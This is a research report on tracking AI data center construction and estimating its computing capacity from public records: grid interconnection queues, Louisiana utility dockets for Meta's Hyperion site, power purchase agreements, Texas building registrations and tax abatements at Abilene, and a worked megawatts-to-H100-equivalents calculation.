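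The law is in force, but the state has been changing the review process around it. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved Batch Zero, a process in which ERCOT studies large requests together. ERCOT had mostly studied them one by one, which made it hard to account for several big projects competing for the same lines. ERCOT's proposed rules for Batch Zero also called for customers to disclose similar requests.

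Abbott's August 3 audit order then paused all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about a tenth of the 474 GW in the queue, so BloombergNEF evidently did not expect all of it to arrive soon.

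ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers for the audit (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Oncor alone has nearly twice that many requests, although its count includes industrial customers and probably many early-stage projects. The provisional Batch Zero categories depend on the audit confirming what developers reported. The findings, due on December 10, will be the first broad check of the Texas queue. It is unclear how much of the ownership and financial information will be made public.

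### The federal large-load proceeding

The federal effort began in October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. FERC opened docket RM26-4, which drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, rather than one national rule. Its chairman, Laura Swett, argued that this would be faster, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. ERCOT is not among the six, because most of its business falls under state authority.

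In each order, FERC told a grid operator to defend its current rules or propose better ones. For PJM, it suggested defining large loads as those of 50 MW or more, excluding sites that share a grid connection with a power plant, which it is handling separately. It also suggested a non-refundable application fee, disclosure of similar requests, financial commitments that rise as a project moves through the studies, and a limit of 60 to 90 days for the studies.

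Another proposal would make exaggerated requests expensive, which an application fee of a few thousand dollars does not. A utility requesting service for a large load would have to guarantee a minimum payment based on the megawatts it requested, and it could back that guarantee with security posted by the data center company. If the company asked for 2,000 MW and used 500 MW, the guarantee would still require payment for the grid capacity left idle.

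These ideas are not yet binding. The June orders did not change any grid operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). FERC later extended the deadline for replies to mid-November, and the major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would give PJM a fuller picture of supply and demand, but the review would take much longer than FERC had in mind.

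Under a plan PJM proposed, large customers that had not brought matching new generation would have been the first to lose power. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

In the part of the June order most useful to outsiders, FERC asked PJM to justify its rules or change them so that it would post the total large load proposed in each zone on a searchable page. PJM would also list the grid upgrades each request needs, by type of equipment, with estimated costs. The totals would still include speculative projects, and customers could remain anonymous. But an entry for a new substation and high-voltage line tied to a single request would give researchers something to look for in land records and satellite images, possibly before construction began.

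## Utility cases and power purchase agreements

A request for grid power can stay confidential, but if the utility has to build power plants to meet it, the project usually becomes public. In many states, the utility must apply to the state utility commission and explain in a public docket why it needs the plants. The application may disclose where the data center is, when it will need power and roughly how much, even though the data center company files nothing. In the clearest example, Entergy Louisiana has applied in two separate cases for ten gas plants to serve Meta's Hyperion data center.

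### Why utilities have to justify new plants

Most homes and businesses in a regulated utility's territory cannot buy electricity from anyone else. The utility charges them for the cost of its plants plus a profit. *Meta Hides Data Center Info* (Arbaje, 2026), an analysis from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the Hyperion plans, reports that Entergy Louisiana may earn about 9.7% on what it builds. A utility therefore earns more by building more, and without oversight it could build plants nobody needs and charge its customers for them.

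Under a 1983 order, Louisiana's Public Service Commission has to certify that a new power plant serves "the public convenience and necessity." For approval, a utility must show that it expects new demand. If most of that demand comes from one customer, the utility has to describe the customer's project in some detail and explain who will pay if the customer leaves.

Other parties can join the case, send the utility written questions and cross-examine its witnesses. In the first Hyperion case, these parties included Walmart, Occidental Chemical and the Sierra Club. Together with the commission's staff, they asked more than 1,400 questions, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Large power users like Walmart pay experts to examine the utility's figures because the case can affect their electricity bills, and outsiders can read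 much of the experts' work for free.

Meta took no part in that case. Entergy argued that neither Meta nor its subsidiary could have filed the application, because neither is a public utility. The administrative law judge agreed that the commission could decide without them, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. Much of the information about the data center is therefore secondhand. When opponents asked for studies supporting the amount of power the customer wanted, Entergy had none. It had also taken the schedule for increasing demand from the customer, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion*.

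This kind of evidence is not available everywhere. In most of Texas, competing companies build power plants at their own risk and do not need a commission to certify them, so the gas plant at Abilene produced air permits but no comparable case. A utility with enough spare capacity may also be able to serve a data center under an existing rate. According to *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel* (Kunkel, 2025), written for two groups opposing the application, Entergy maintained that its contract with Meta's subsidiary did not need approval because it used an existing rate. The project came before the commission because it required new plants and power lines.

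### The first three gas plants

The customer in the first case is Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary that was formed in Delaware on March 15, 2024, and registered in Louisiana that July. Neither record would have meant much to someone who did not already know the name Laidley.

Entergy filed its application on October 30, 2024, in docket U-37425. It asked to build three gas plants of 754 MW each, 2,262 MW in all, to serve a single customer in north Louisiana. The commission published the application in its official bulletin on November 8. Meta and the state announced the data center on December 4, five weeks after the filing and just under four weeks after the bulletin.

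It is less clear whether an outsider could have linked the application to Meta in that time. In a footnote to a later ruling, the judge noted that Entergy had never filed an updated version of the testimony that names Meta, but assumed the name was now public. This suggests Entergy originally treated the name as confidential. Even so, a customer that needed 2,262 MW of new plants in a rural part of the state would have stood out.

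New information continued to appear in the docket after the announcement. On February 12, 2025, Entergy disclosed that the customer had asked for more power since the application. The public version of Kunkel's testimony omits the size of the increase but shows that it required additional transmission equipment. Entergy also disclosed that the third plant would be in Killona, near New Orleans, at the other end of the state from the data center. A search for large gas plants near the site would therefore have missed a third of the new capacity.

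After a three-day hearing in July, the commission considered a settlement among Entergy, the commission's staff and three of the other parties. It approved the plants on August 20, 2025, about two months before its original target date. The discussion fills nearly 90 pages of the published transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025).

This docket continues to show the project's progress, while an air permit file may show little once the agency has issued the permit. The settlement requires Entergy to report on construction every quarter and to tell the commission immediately if the plants are going to be late or over budget. A report from May 2026 put the cost of the plants and transmission at $4.42 billion, up from $3.96 billion. In November, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) also reported that one of the plants was over its original budget.

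Construction of the two plants near the data center, which Entergy calls the Franklin Farms Power Station, began in December 2025. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground on New, State-of-the-Art Generation Facilities* does not mention Meta in its opening paragraphs, but a reader who knew the docket would recognize the plants.

### Seven more plants for the expansion

Entergy filed the second application, docket U-37882, on March 25, 2026. Arbaje dates it to April, but Entergy's lawyer gave the March date at a commission meeting, according to the transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026). Entergy asked for seven more plants of the same size to serve Evest LLC, another Meta subsidiary, which plans to build next to the first data center. If the commission agrees, the two sites will account for ten plants with a combined capacity of 7,540 MW.

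This time the application gave almost no advance warning. Meta and Entergy announced the expansion on March 27, according to the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). The commission published the application in its bulletin the same day.

Entergy Louisiana's newspaper notice of the application was even vaguer. It described only "a new customer proposing to site a facility in northeast Louisiana" and did not mention Meta, Evest or a data center. It did name the rate the customer would pay, which is for large users with a high load factor, meaning that their average demand is close to their peak. Data centers fit that description, but so do some chemical plants and steel mills.

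The second case is moving faster because the commission adopted an expedited process, the Lightning Initiative, in December 2025. Under this process, the commission aims to decide within eight months, and a qualifying utility can build plants without first seeking competing bids. The utility must still explain its plans and get them certified (Louisiana Public Service Commission, *Undocketed Technical Conference*, 2026). There is therefore still a public docket, but opponents have less time to examine it. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, complained in April that the 1,200-page application alone needed significant time to review.

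Mckendry (2026) reports in *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* that Meta was not on the witness list for the hearing scheduled to open on October 7. In August the commission had voted 3–1 against making Meta disclose information on jobs and power demand, according to McEwen (2026) in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*. Arbaje (2026) reports in *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* that opponents have appealed.

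The commission is due to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026. Landowners in the path of the power lines have sued over the faster approvals (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*). Other groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted the faster process without telling the public (Hawkins, December 2, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

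### What the testimony shows

The most convenient sources are the public versions of testimony from the opponents' experts, who summarize hundreds of pages of Entergy's filings. Kunkel did this in the first case and Burgess (2026) in the second. Both argue that other customers could pay for Meta's power, so their cost forecasts may be less reliable. The equipment lists in their testimony are safer to use because they come from Entergy.

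| | First case (U-37425) | Second case (U-37882) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Laidley LLC | Evest LLC |
| Gas plants | Three, 2,262 MW | Seven, 5,278 MW |
| Location | Two in Richland Parish, one in Killona | Four in Richland Parish, three in Pointe Coupee Parish |
| Planned start | Two in December 2028, one in December 2029 | March 2030 to June 2031 |
| Estimated cost of plants | $3.2 billion at first | $12.9 billion |
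| Batteries | None | Three, 760 MW |
| Longest new power lines | About 60 miles | About 150 and 90 miles |
| Length of contract | 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions | 20 years |
| Customer's peak demand | Withheld | Withheld, but above 1 GW |

The number of plants and their capacity are the strongest evidence of the project's scale. Cost is a poor substitute because the cost per megawatt varies. The first three plants were originally expected to cost about $1.4 million per megawatt, while the next seven would cost about $2.4 million. An outsider who applied the first case's rate to the second case's $12.9 billion would estimate about 9,100 MW, which is over 70% too high.

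The long power lines connect distant parts of Entergy's network, so they give little indication of the data center's exact location. Shorter lines and substations are more helpful. In the second case, Meta's subsidiary would pay for 20 to 30 miles of 230-kilovolt lines and nine switching stations, due in August 2030. The first settlement lists six customer substations and a larger one, Smalling, beside an existing 500-kilovolt line. Researchers can look for this equipment in satellite images to check whether construction is on schedule.

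A data center can open before the power plants planned for it, because a utility can supply a new site from its existing network in the meantime. Epoch AI expected Hyperion's first phase in January 2028, almost a year before the first gas plants are due. For the expansion, Burgess says Entergy expects the customer to reach its full contracted demand in September 2031, which is more useful than the plants' start dates. The public version omits the dates on which Entergy would begin supplying power for construction and for testing the equipment.

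Meta's long contracts suggest that it is committed to the site, especially because it must make minimum payments. But Meta could leave early, and Burgess argues that Entergy might then keep the plants and seek to recover their remaining cost from other customers. Still, the contracts are much stronger evidence that a data center will be built than Fermi's permit for a gas plant with no tenant.

### What the public version leaves out

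The main omission is how much electricity the data center will use. The public testimony in both cases leaves out its peak demand, and Burgess's also leaves out the load factor and a chart of how demand will grow. Mckendry reports that Entergy put the expansion's demand at more than 1 GW. That is true but not very informative, because the proposed gas plants alone would supply more than five times as much.

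Arbaje writes that Meta wants peak computing demand at the site to reach about 5,000 MW, well below the ten plants' capacity of 7,540 MW. One reason for the gap is that a utility needs spare capacity in case a plant fails or demand elsewhere rises, and Entergy plans to use these plants for all its customers. Arbaje may also be counting only IT power, in which case facility power would be about 6,000 MW at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.2, and the plants' capacity would exceed the site's peak by about 25% instead of 50%. Either way, using the plants' capacity as an estimate of the data center's demand would overstate it.

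Some omitted figures are easy to find elsewhere in the same document. The public version of Burgess's testimony leaves out the batteries' total capacity in one passage, but a table two pages later lists them at 200, 200 and 360 MW. The testimony also omits Entergy's estimate of the net benefit to other customers in one place and gives it as $1.968 billion in another.

Entergy's demand figure is uncertain even for people who can read the confidential version. The company relied on Meta's projection and did not examine what would happen if the data center used less power. Burgess considers this a serious gap because chips may become more efficient and business plans may change over 20 years. The gap also matters to anyone using the case to estimate computing capacity, because the peak demand would still be the customer's forecast even if it became public.

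Customers' names can also appear in unrelated cases. A response from Entergy Louisiana shows that, in docket U-37853, the commission's staff asked for Entergy's plans to serve "large load customers such as Laidley, Evest, Hyundai." Searching all of a commission's dockets for a subsidiary's name may therefore find more than searching only the subsidiary's own case.

### Power purchase agreements

Some AI companies also sign power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy the output of a power plant. These contracts can cover hundreds of megawatts and last 20 years, and companies often publicize them. But many have no connection to a particular data center.

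Under a physical agreement, the seller delivers electricity to a specified place, such as a point on the grid or a data center next door. Under a financial agreement, also called a virtual power purchase agreement, no electricity passes from seller to buyer. The plant sells its power on the open market, and the two companies settle the difference between the market price and a price they agreed in advance:

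payment to the buyer = (market price − agreed price) × megawatt-hours generated

Suppose the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the plant generates 100,000 megawatt-hours in a month. The seller pays the buyer $1 million if the market price is $60, and the buyer pays the seller $1 million if it is $40. The seller gets a predictable income, and the buyer usually gets certificates that let it claim the plant's clean power. The data center can be in another state and buy its electricity from the utility there.

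Only physical power purchase agreements help to locate a site, and only if the delivery point is fairly precise. If the seller delivers to a regional trading hub, the buyer's site could be almost anywhere in the region.

In June 2025, Talen Energy announced that it would supply Amazon with up to 1,920 MW from its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. This agreement is one of the more useful examples because Amazon has a data center campus beside the plant, which links the contract to a real site. The campus may not use all 1,920 MW, because Talen said it could also deliver power to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania.

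Meta's agreement with Constellation, announced the same month, is much less useful for finding a data center. It covers 1,121 MW from the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois for 20 years from June 2027. The plant will continue to supply the local grid while Meta gets credit for the clean energy, so the contract is not evidence of a 1.1 GW data center near Clinton.

Clean energy commitments can also cause double counting within a single utility case. In Louisiana, Evest could subscribe to up to 2,500 MW of renewable power through Entergy, in addition to the gas plants. Adding the two would overstate the data center's demand, because the solar or wind power would offset some of the gas use over the year rather than supply additional computers.

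### Where these contracts appear

Power purchase agreements are usually easiest to find in press releases, which tend to give the plant, the megawatts and the start date but may omit the price and the delivery point. Press releases are also promotional, so a phrase like "powering our AI" may describe a financial contract with no physical link to the AI cluster.

Securities filings are more reliable. A publicly traded US company must report a contract that is important to its business and outside its normal course, generally within four business days. The seller is more likely to have to report a deal than the buyer, since a contract that transforms a power producer's finances may be minor for Amazon or Meta. Even without a power purchase agreement, a utility's statements to investors can show the effect of a large customer. In April 2026 Entergy's parent company raised its four-year spending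 plan by nearly a third to $57 billion, mainly to build gas plants for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026).

Wholesale power sellers also file Electric Quarterly Reports with FERC, listing buyers, contract dates, quantities, prices and delivery points. The reports normally exclude purely financial contracts and a data center's purchases from its local utility, which are retail sales. But some technology companies trade wholesale power through subsidiaries such as Google Energy LLC, and their purchases can appear under the subsidiary's name.

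### The Tennessee Valley Authority and xAI

xAI's Memphis data center left a record of its power demand without either a power plant case or a power purchase agreement. Memphis's city-owned utility buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that does not answer to a state commission. TVA requires its own board to approve new customers above 100 MW. On November 7, 2024, the board approved 150 MW for xAI.

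This was a good public indication of the site's size. It named the company, gave a figure close to the 140 MW that xAI had started up using gas turbines, and came before any air permit for the site. xAI did not apply for a turbine permit until January 2025, and the county health department issued one that July.

xAI began training models at Colossus in the summer of 2024, before the board voted, so the vote would have helped an outsider measure the data center but not discover it before it was running.

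## Zoning, building and tax-incentive records

A company usually needs a site before it can build a power plant or a substation, so it often deals publicly with a city or county first. Local records can therefore predate the air permits and utility cases for the same project. At Abilene, officials disclosed in 2021, three years before work on the AI data center began, that the site might draw more than 1 GW. They took much longer to disclose who would use the site.

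### Zoning, site plans and building registrations

Zoning separates conflicting land uses, such as factories and homes. In a rezoning application, a landowner asks to use parcels for something the current rules do not allow. The file normally includes the boundaries, the acreage and the owner's name, but the proposed use may be as vague as "light industrial." A site plan usually follows. Planners use this scale drawing to check drainage, road access and distances from neighbors, so it can show the number of data halls and where the substation and generators will stand.

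In Hutto, Texas, developers bought a 224.5-acre tract for a data center campus. Taylor Press reported that the city annexed the land and zoned it for light industry at its June 15 council meeting. The city had first approved a tax incentive on June 6, but its details were not available until the council approved the final terms on July 20. A resident who saw only the zoning decision would have learned little more than that a large industrial project was coming.

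Texas's disability access law creates another useful record. The state reviews building plans for accessibility, and projects that cost $50,000 or more generally have to register, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *EAB at a Glance*. Local officials may not accept a building permit application until they have checked that the project is registered, as Sparks (2022) explains in a presentation on the law. Even a data center with few visitors therefore gets a page in a state database. The page lists its address, floor area, estimated cost, planned dates and owner, but not its power capacity or chips.

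The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation tells applicants that the listed owner must hold title to the property and match the county's appraisal records. Giving false information is a violation. The listed owner can still be a shell company, but an outsider can at least look up the same name in the county's files.

### What companies promise in return for a tax break

When a local government gives up property tax under an abatement agreement, the agreement usually states how much the company will invest in return, how many people it will employ and by what dates. It may also include a clawback, a clause that lets the government recover money or property if the company does not meet these commitments.

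In its *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for a state award, the Development Corporation of Abilene recommends tying each stage of a tax abatement to an investment milestone. An agreement structured this way would show the order in which a developer expects to build, which few other local records show.

Texas officials also have to report abatements to the state. On a form from the Texas Comptroller (2024), they enter the estimated value of the incentives, say whether there is a clawback and upload a signed copy of the agreement. A researcher who cannot get the agreement from the city can therefore ask the Comptroller for it. Epoch AI used an abatement agreement in its research on Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

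Promises in these agreements are probably best read as minimums. A company that promises too much may lose part of its tax break, so it has reason to promise less than it expects to deliver. The Abilene corporation describes its targets for investment and jobs as "intentionally conservative." Companies have mostly had the opposite incentive with grid requests, because asking for too many megawatts has cost little. Press releases are less reliable than signed agreements, since a company can announce a large investment without owing anything if it later spends less.

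Officials often publish a forecast of the tax they will still collect. If the tax rate and the share they are waiving are also public, an outsider can work back to the value of the property:

taxable value = yearly tax revenue ÷ (tax rate × share of the tax still due)

If a city expects $6 million a year from a data center, has a 1% tax rate and is waiving 80% of the tax, the data center's taxable value would be $3 billion. That value could include the chips, because Texas localities can tax equipment as well as buildings. Hutto's agreement, for example, exempts half the taxable value of the campus's tangible personal property, which includes movable equipment such as servers, for ten years. Abilene's development corporation forecast $22.6 million a year for the city and about $18 million for the county once all eight buildings were complete. Estimating the taxable value from those forecasts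 would require the terms of the abatements, and the estimate would be rough because equipment loses taxable value as it ages.

### The Abilene site, 2021 to 2025

The Abilene site began as a Bitcoin mining project. The Development Corporation of Abilene's press release *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (December 21, 2021) describes a campus of about 800 acres that would start at 200 MW and could grow past 1 GW. Lancium, a Houston energy technology company, and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 jobs. The project's code name was Artemis. Lancium had the land annexed into the city, and the city and county agreed to their first tax abatements in over a decade.

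The next public step, an announcement by the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) on June 18, 2024, was much less informative. It reported changes to the agreements with Lancium but didn't give a tenant, a building size or an amount of money. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the same month. One neighbor told The Texas Tribune that she did not learn of OpenAI's plans until well after construction began that summer.

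Crusoe then announced the data center. *Crusoe plans new AI data center in Texas* (Oladimeji, 2024) reported on July 19 that the company was building a 200 MW site designed for AI. Expansion Solutions Magazine's *Crusoe to Build Data Center Outside Abilene, Texas* described the site as the first phase of a 1.2 GW development. The building registration came three days after the July 19 report, so it was not the first sign of the project. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists "Project Ludicrous Building 1," a data hall with an estimated cost of $292 million. The listed owner, Abilene DC 1, LLC, has nearly the same name as the applicant on the turbine permit.

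On November 19, local officials announced that Crusoe was building 998,000 square feet of data center on about 90 acres leased from Lancium. The investment was now $3.4 billion, and the tenant was a "Fortune 100" company (the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024)). The building records omit the project's power capacity, but Connect CRE's *JV Building 1M-SF Abilene Data Center*, a notice about its financing, lists 206 MW for the same floor area.

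By the time OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, Crusoe had finished the first building's shell and registered the interior work for two buildings. These records did not name OpenAI, but an outsider could already have known that a very large AI data center was under construction in Abilene, who was building it and roughly how much power it might eventually use.

Crusoe registered the later buildings under another code name, Project Plaid. Building 3, registered on February 13, 2025, is a single-story data center of 484,960 square feet with an estimated cost of $292 million. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a start date of March 21, 2025, and an end date of March 21, 2026. The registration came after OpenAI's announcement but five weeks before construction was due to start.

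The table lists ten of the site's registrations. "Shell" means the structure, and "interior" means the data halls and offices inside it.

| Registered | Work | Estimated cost | Stated start | Before stated start? | Before Stargate announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | Building 1 shell | $292 million | June 1, 2024 | No | Yes |
| September 4, 2024 | Building 1 interior | $140 million | December 12, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
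| December 16, 2024 | Building 2 interior | $384 million | March 24, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| February 13, 2025 | Building 3 shell | $292 million | March 21, 2025 | Yes | No |
| March 10, 2025 | Building 4 shell | $292 million | March 21, 2025 | Yes | No |
| March 25, 2025 | Building 3 interior | $384 million | March 21, 2025 | No | No |
| April 17, 2025 | Building 5 shell | $292 million | May 26, 2025 | Yes | No |
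| May 14, 2025 | Building 8 interior | $384 million | June 23, 2025 | Yes | No |
| December 17, 2025 | Building 9 shell | $6.3 billion | February 21, 2026 | Yes | No |
| December 17, 2025 | Building 10 interior | $6.3 billion | May 2, 2026 | Yes | No |

Only the records from 2021 clearly came before construction of the AI data center as a whole. The June 2024 announcement may have come slightly before or after the first land clearing, and the Building 1 registration came seven weeks after the stated start of work.

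The most revealing detail in the later registrations is the name of Building 4's owner, Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC, which suggests that Crusoe already planned six buildings beyond the first two. Eight days after the Building 4 registration, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) announced an expansion to as many as eight buildings under another name, Project Radiance. It also reported that a 1 GW substation was under construction. Although Crusoe used different companies as owners, the registrations for the first eight buildings in the table share a contact person and telephone number, which makes them easy to connect.

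The dates may be unreliable. The registration for Building 3's interior describes the shell as "existing," although work on the shell was due to start only four days earlier. Crusoe probably reused wording from earlier forms. The shell and interior also have the same start and end dates, which are unlikely to reflect the real construction schedule. Satellite images would be a better guide to when the building went up.

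### Why the stated costs are hard to use

The registrations list Building 3 at $676 million, with $292 million for the shell and $384 million for the interior. Eight such buildings would cost about $5.4 billion. By August 2025, the development corporation was reporting more than $47 billion of investment for the same eight buildings, almost nine times as much.

Chips are the most obvious omission, but they don't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center. Taking two thirds off $47 billion leaves about $16 billion, still nearly three times the total implied by the registrations. The forms probably also leave out the cost of much of the power and cooling equipment.

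The $6.3 billion entries for Buildings 9 and 10 make comparison even harder. At 738,382 square feet, Building 9 is about 50% larger than Building 3, but its shell has an estimated cost per square foot 14 times as high. Perhaps this figure includes chips. The shell of Building 9 and the interior of Building 10 also have exactly the same estimated cost, which is odd. Crusoe may have entered a total for a larger part of the project on both forms, in which case adding the two entries would count the same money twice.

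Floor area is more dependable. Eight buildings of about 485,000 square feet each total about 3.9 million square feet, close to the 4 million in the development corporation's award entry.

### Louisiana's incentives for Meta

In Louisiana, the first public sign of Meta's plans was a change to a bill about rural broadband. Meta told state officials in February 2024 that it would not build there without a sales tax exemption for its servers and other equipment, according to Riegel (2025), in *The behind-the-scenes story of how Meta's $10 billion data center came to Louisiana*. Legislators could pass rebates but not tax exemptions in that year's regular session, so they rewrote a bill offering a rebate on broadband equipment to cover data centers. Governor Jeff Landry signed it on June 19, and legislators turned the rebate into an exemption in a special session in November.

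The bill was public throughout, but only one member of the House Appropriations Committee seems to have questioned the change. Even a careful reader of it would have learned only that Louisiana wanted to attract data centers.

Louisiana's Act 730 exempts data center equipment and software from state and local sales tax for 20 years, with an option for 10 more. To qualify, a company must invest at least $200 million and create at least 50 jobs by July 1, 2029, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion AI-Optimized Data Center*. These minimums are a poor guide to the size of Meta's Hyperion data center, because the company's first announced investment was 50 times the required amount and it expected to create ten times as many jobs.

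A more specific clue came in July 2024, when commissioners in Richland Parish approved tax breaks for Meta's subsidiary Laidley LLC (Angelo 2026, *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion in tax breaks*). Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break for its $10 billion AI data center* describes the vote as quiet. The vote came about three months before Entergy applied to build the gas plants and five months before Meta's announcement. A large local tax break for an unknown Delaware company would have been a good reason to look more closely at Richland Parish.

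The $3.3 billion is a later estimate by Sherwood News, and there is no sign that the commissioners voted on that amount. Sherwood assumed that Meta would spend about $35 billion on chips and multiplied that by Louisiana's combined state and local sales tax rate of 9.56%. The parish could not have waived the state's share, so its vote probably concerned local taxes. A researcher at Good Jobs First considers the estimate conservative. Meta would save more if it replaced its chips during the 20 years.

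If Sherwood's assumption is roughly right, the chips alone would cost three and a half times as much as the $10 billion project that Meta announced, so the $10 billion must have excluded most of them. In July 2026 Meta raised its commitment to $50 billion and planned to expand the campus to more than 3,200 acres, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026).

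Meta also negotiated a property tax cut through a payment in lieu of taxes, in which a company makes agreed payments instead of paying the normal tax. The cut could reach 80%, according to documents obtained by Businessweek. In return, Meta promised 300 full-time jobs by 2031 and 500 by 2035, with average pay of at least 150% of the state average. Missing the targets would reduce the tax break but not cancel it.

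Someone who checked only Richland Parish's own boards could have missed this agreement. Riegel reports that the parish board that should have issued it was defunct, so the state's lawyer asked the Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority to issue it instead.

Meta acquired the land in a separate deal. The state had bought 1,440 acres there in 2006, hoping to attract a Toyota factory. It could not sell the land to Meta without public bidding, so it arranged a long-term lease with a clawback in case Meta invested too little. It later changed the law and sold the land to Meta for $12.5 million. Meta also wanted the parish to change its zoning so that a future parish government could not interfere with its use of the site.

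Some incentive filings came too late to reveal the project. Meta began applying for state incentive programs in the summer of 2025, more than six months after it announced the data center, according to *Meta and Hyundai are going after these state tax incentives* (Duchmann, 2025).

### Beneficiaries and users

Most states that subsidize data centers do not name the recipients, so a tax break that is easy to find in one state could be very hard to find in another. Statewide totals are easier to get, but they don't identify individual sites. For example, Angelo reports that the Texas comptroller raised its estimate of the state's data center tax breaks from $150 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion a year.

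These records also depend on governments continuing to offer tax breaks. Lawmakers in at least 28 states have proposed substantial changes to their data center incentives, and nine states have considered repealing them. Repeal would save public money but end the applications and agreements in which companies describe their plans.

Even when a record names the beneficiary, another company may use the computers. Two months after the Stargate announcement, Abilene's development corporation still did not name the tenants because some of the companies had not made a formal announcement. Its award entry that summer named Oracle, which leases the data center and supplies computing to OpenAI.

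The user can also change after registration. Crusoe registered Buildings 9 and 10 in December 2025, apparently for an expansion first planned for OpenAI and Oracle. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had dropped its plans and that Crusoe would build two new buildings for Microsoft. Nvidia and Meta had reportedly shown interest in between, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). The tenant field for Building 10 contains a person's name instead of a company's. The same name appears for Building 1, but by March the two buildings had different planned users.

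## Estimating computing capacity from a filing

Permits and local records cover land, buildings and power equipment but rarely give the number of chips a company will install, so outsiders have to estimate it from the power supply. Epoch AI publishes its method in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. The arithmetic takes only three steps, but choosing the right megawatt figure to start from is harder.

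### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

The first step takes out the power that goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

Epoch AI's default ratios are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, but a site that cools with air, for example, tends to need a higher ratio than one that evaporates water.

The second step converts IT power into chips:

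number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Power per chip is the manufacturer's rating for one AI chip alone. Server overhead covers the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers and adds another 14%. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the two overheads together multiply chip power by 1.74, so a chip rated at 1.2 kilowatts (kW) needs about 2.1 kW of IT power.

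Chips differ in speed, so the last step expresses them in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

The divisor is the H100's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that speed, 3.958 quadrillion operations per second, because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some calculations. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because most of those runs don't use the shortcut. Halving the speed of one chip but not the other makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

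### The calculation for Abilene

Epoch AI estimates that each of the eight buildings at the Stargate site in Abilene has 147 MW of facility power. The table applies the three steps to that figure, assuming that each chip draws 1.2 kW and performs 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which is about right for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| | Calculation for one building | One building | Eight buildings |
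|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Epoch AI's estimate | 147 MW | 1,176 MW |
| IT power | 147 MW ÷ 1.4 | 105 MW | 840 MW |
| Chips | 105,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) | About 50,000 | About 400,000 |
| Operations per second | 50,000 × 5 quadrillion | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| H100-equivalents | 2.5 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 quadrillion | About 126,000 | About 1.01 million |

Epoch AI's tracking page for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, gives almost the same totals: 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents.

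Company disclosures support the assumptions about the chip. Crusoe has reported 103 MW of IT power and 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, or 2.06 kW per chip. Dividing that by 1.74 gives 1.18 kW for the chip itself. Epoch AI's total for the site implies a speed of just over 5 quadrillion operations a second per chip. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that the six buildings it had delivered represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each.

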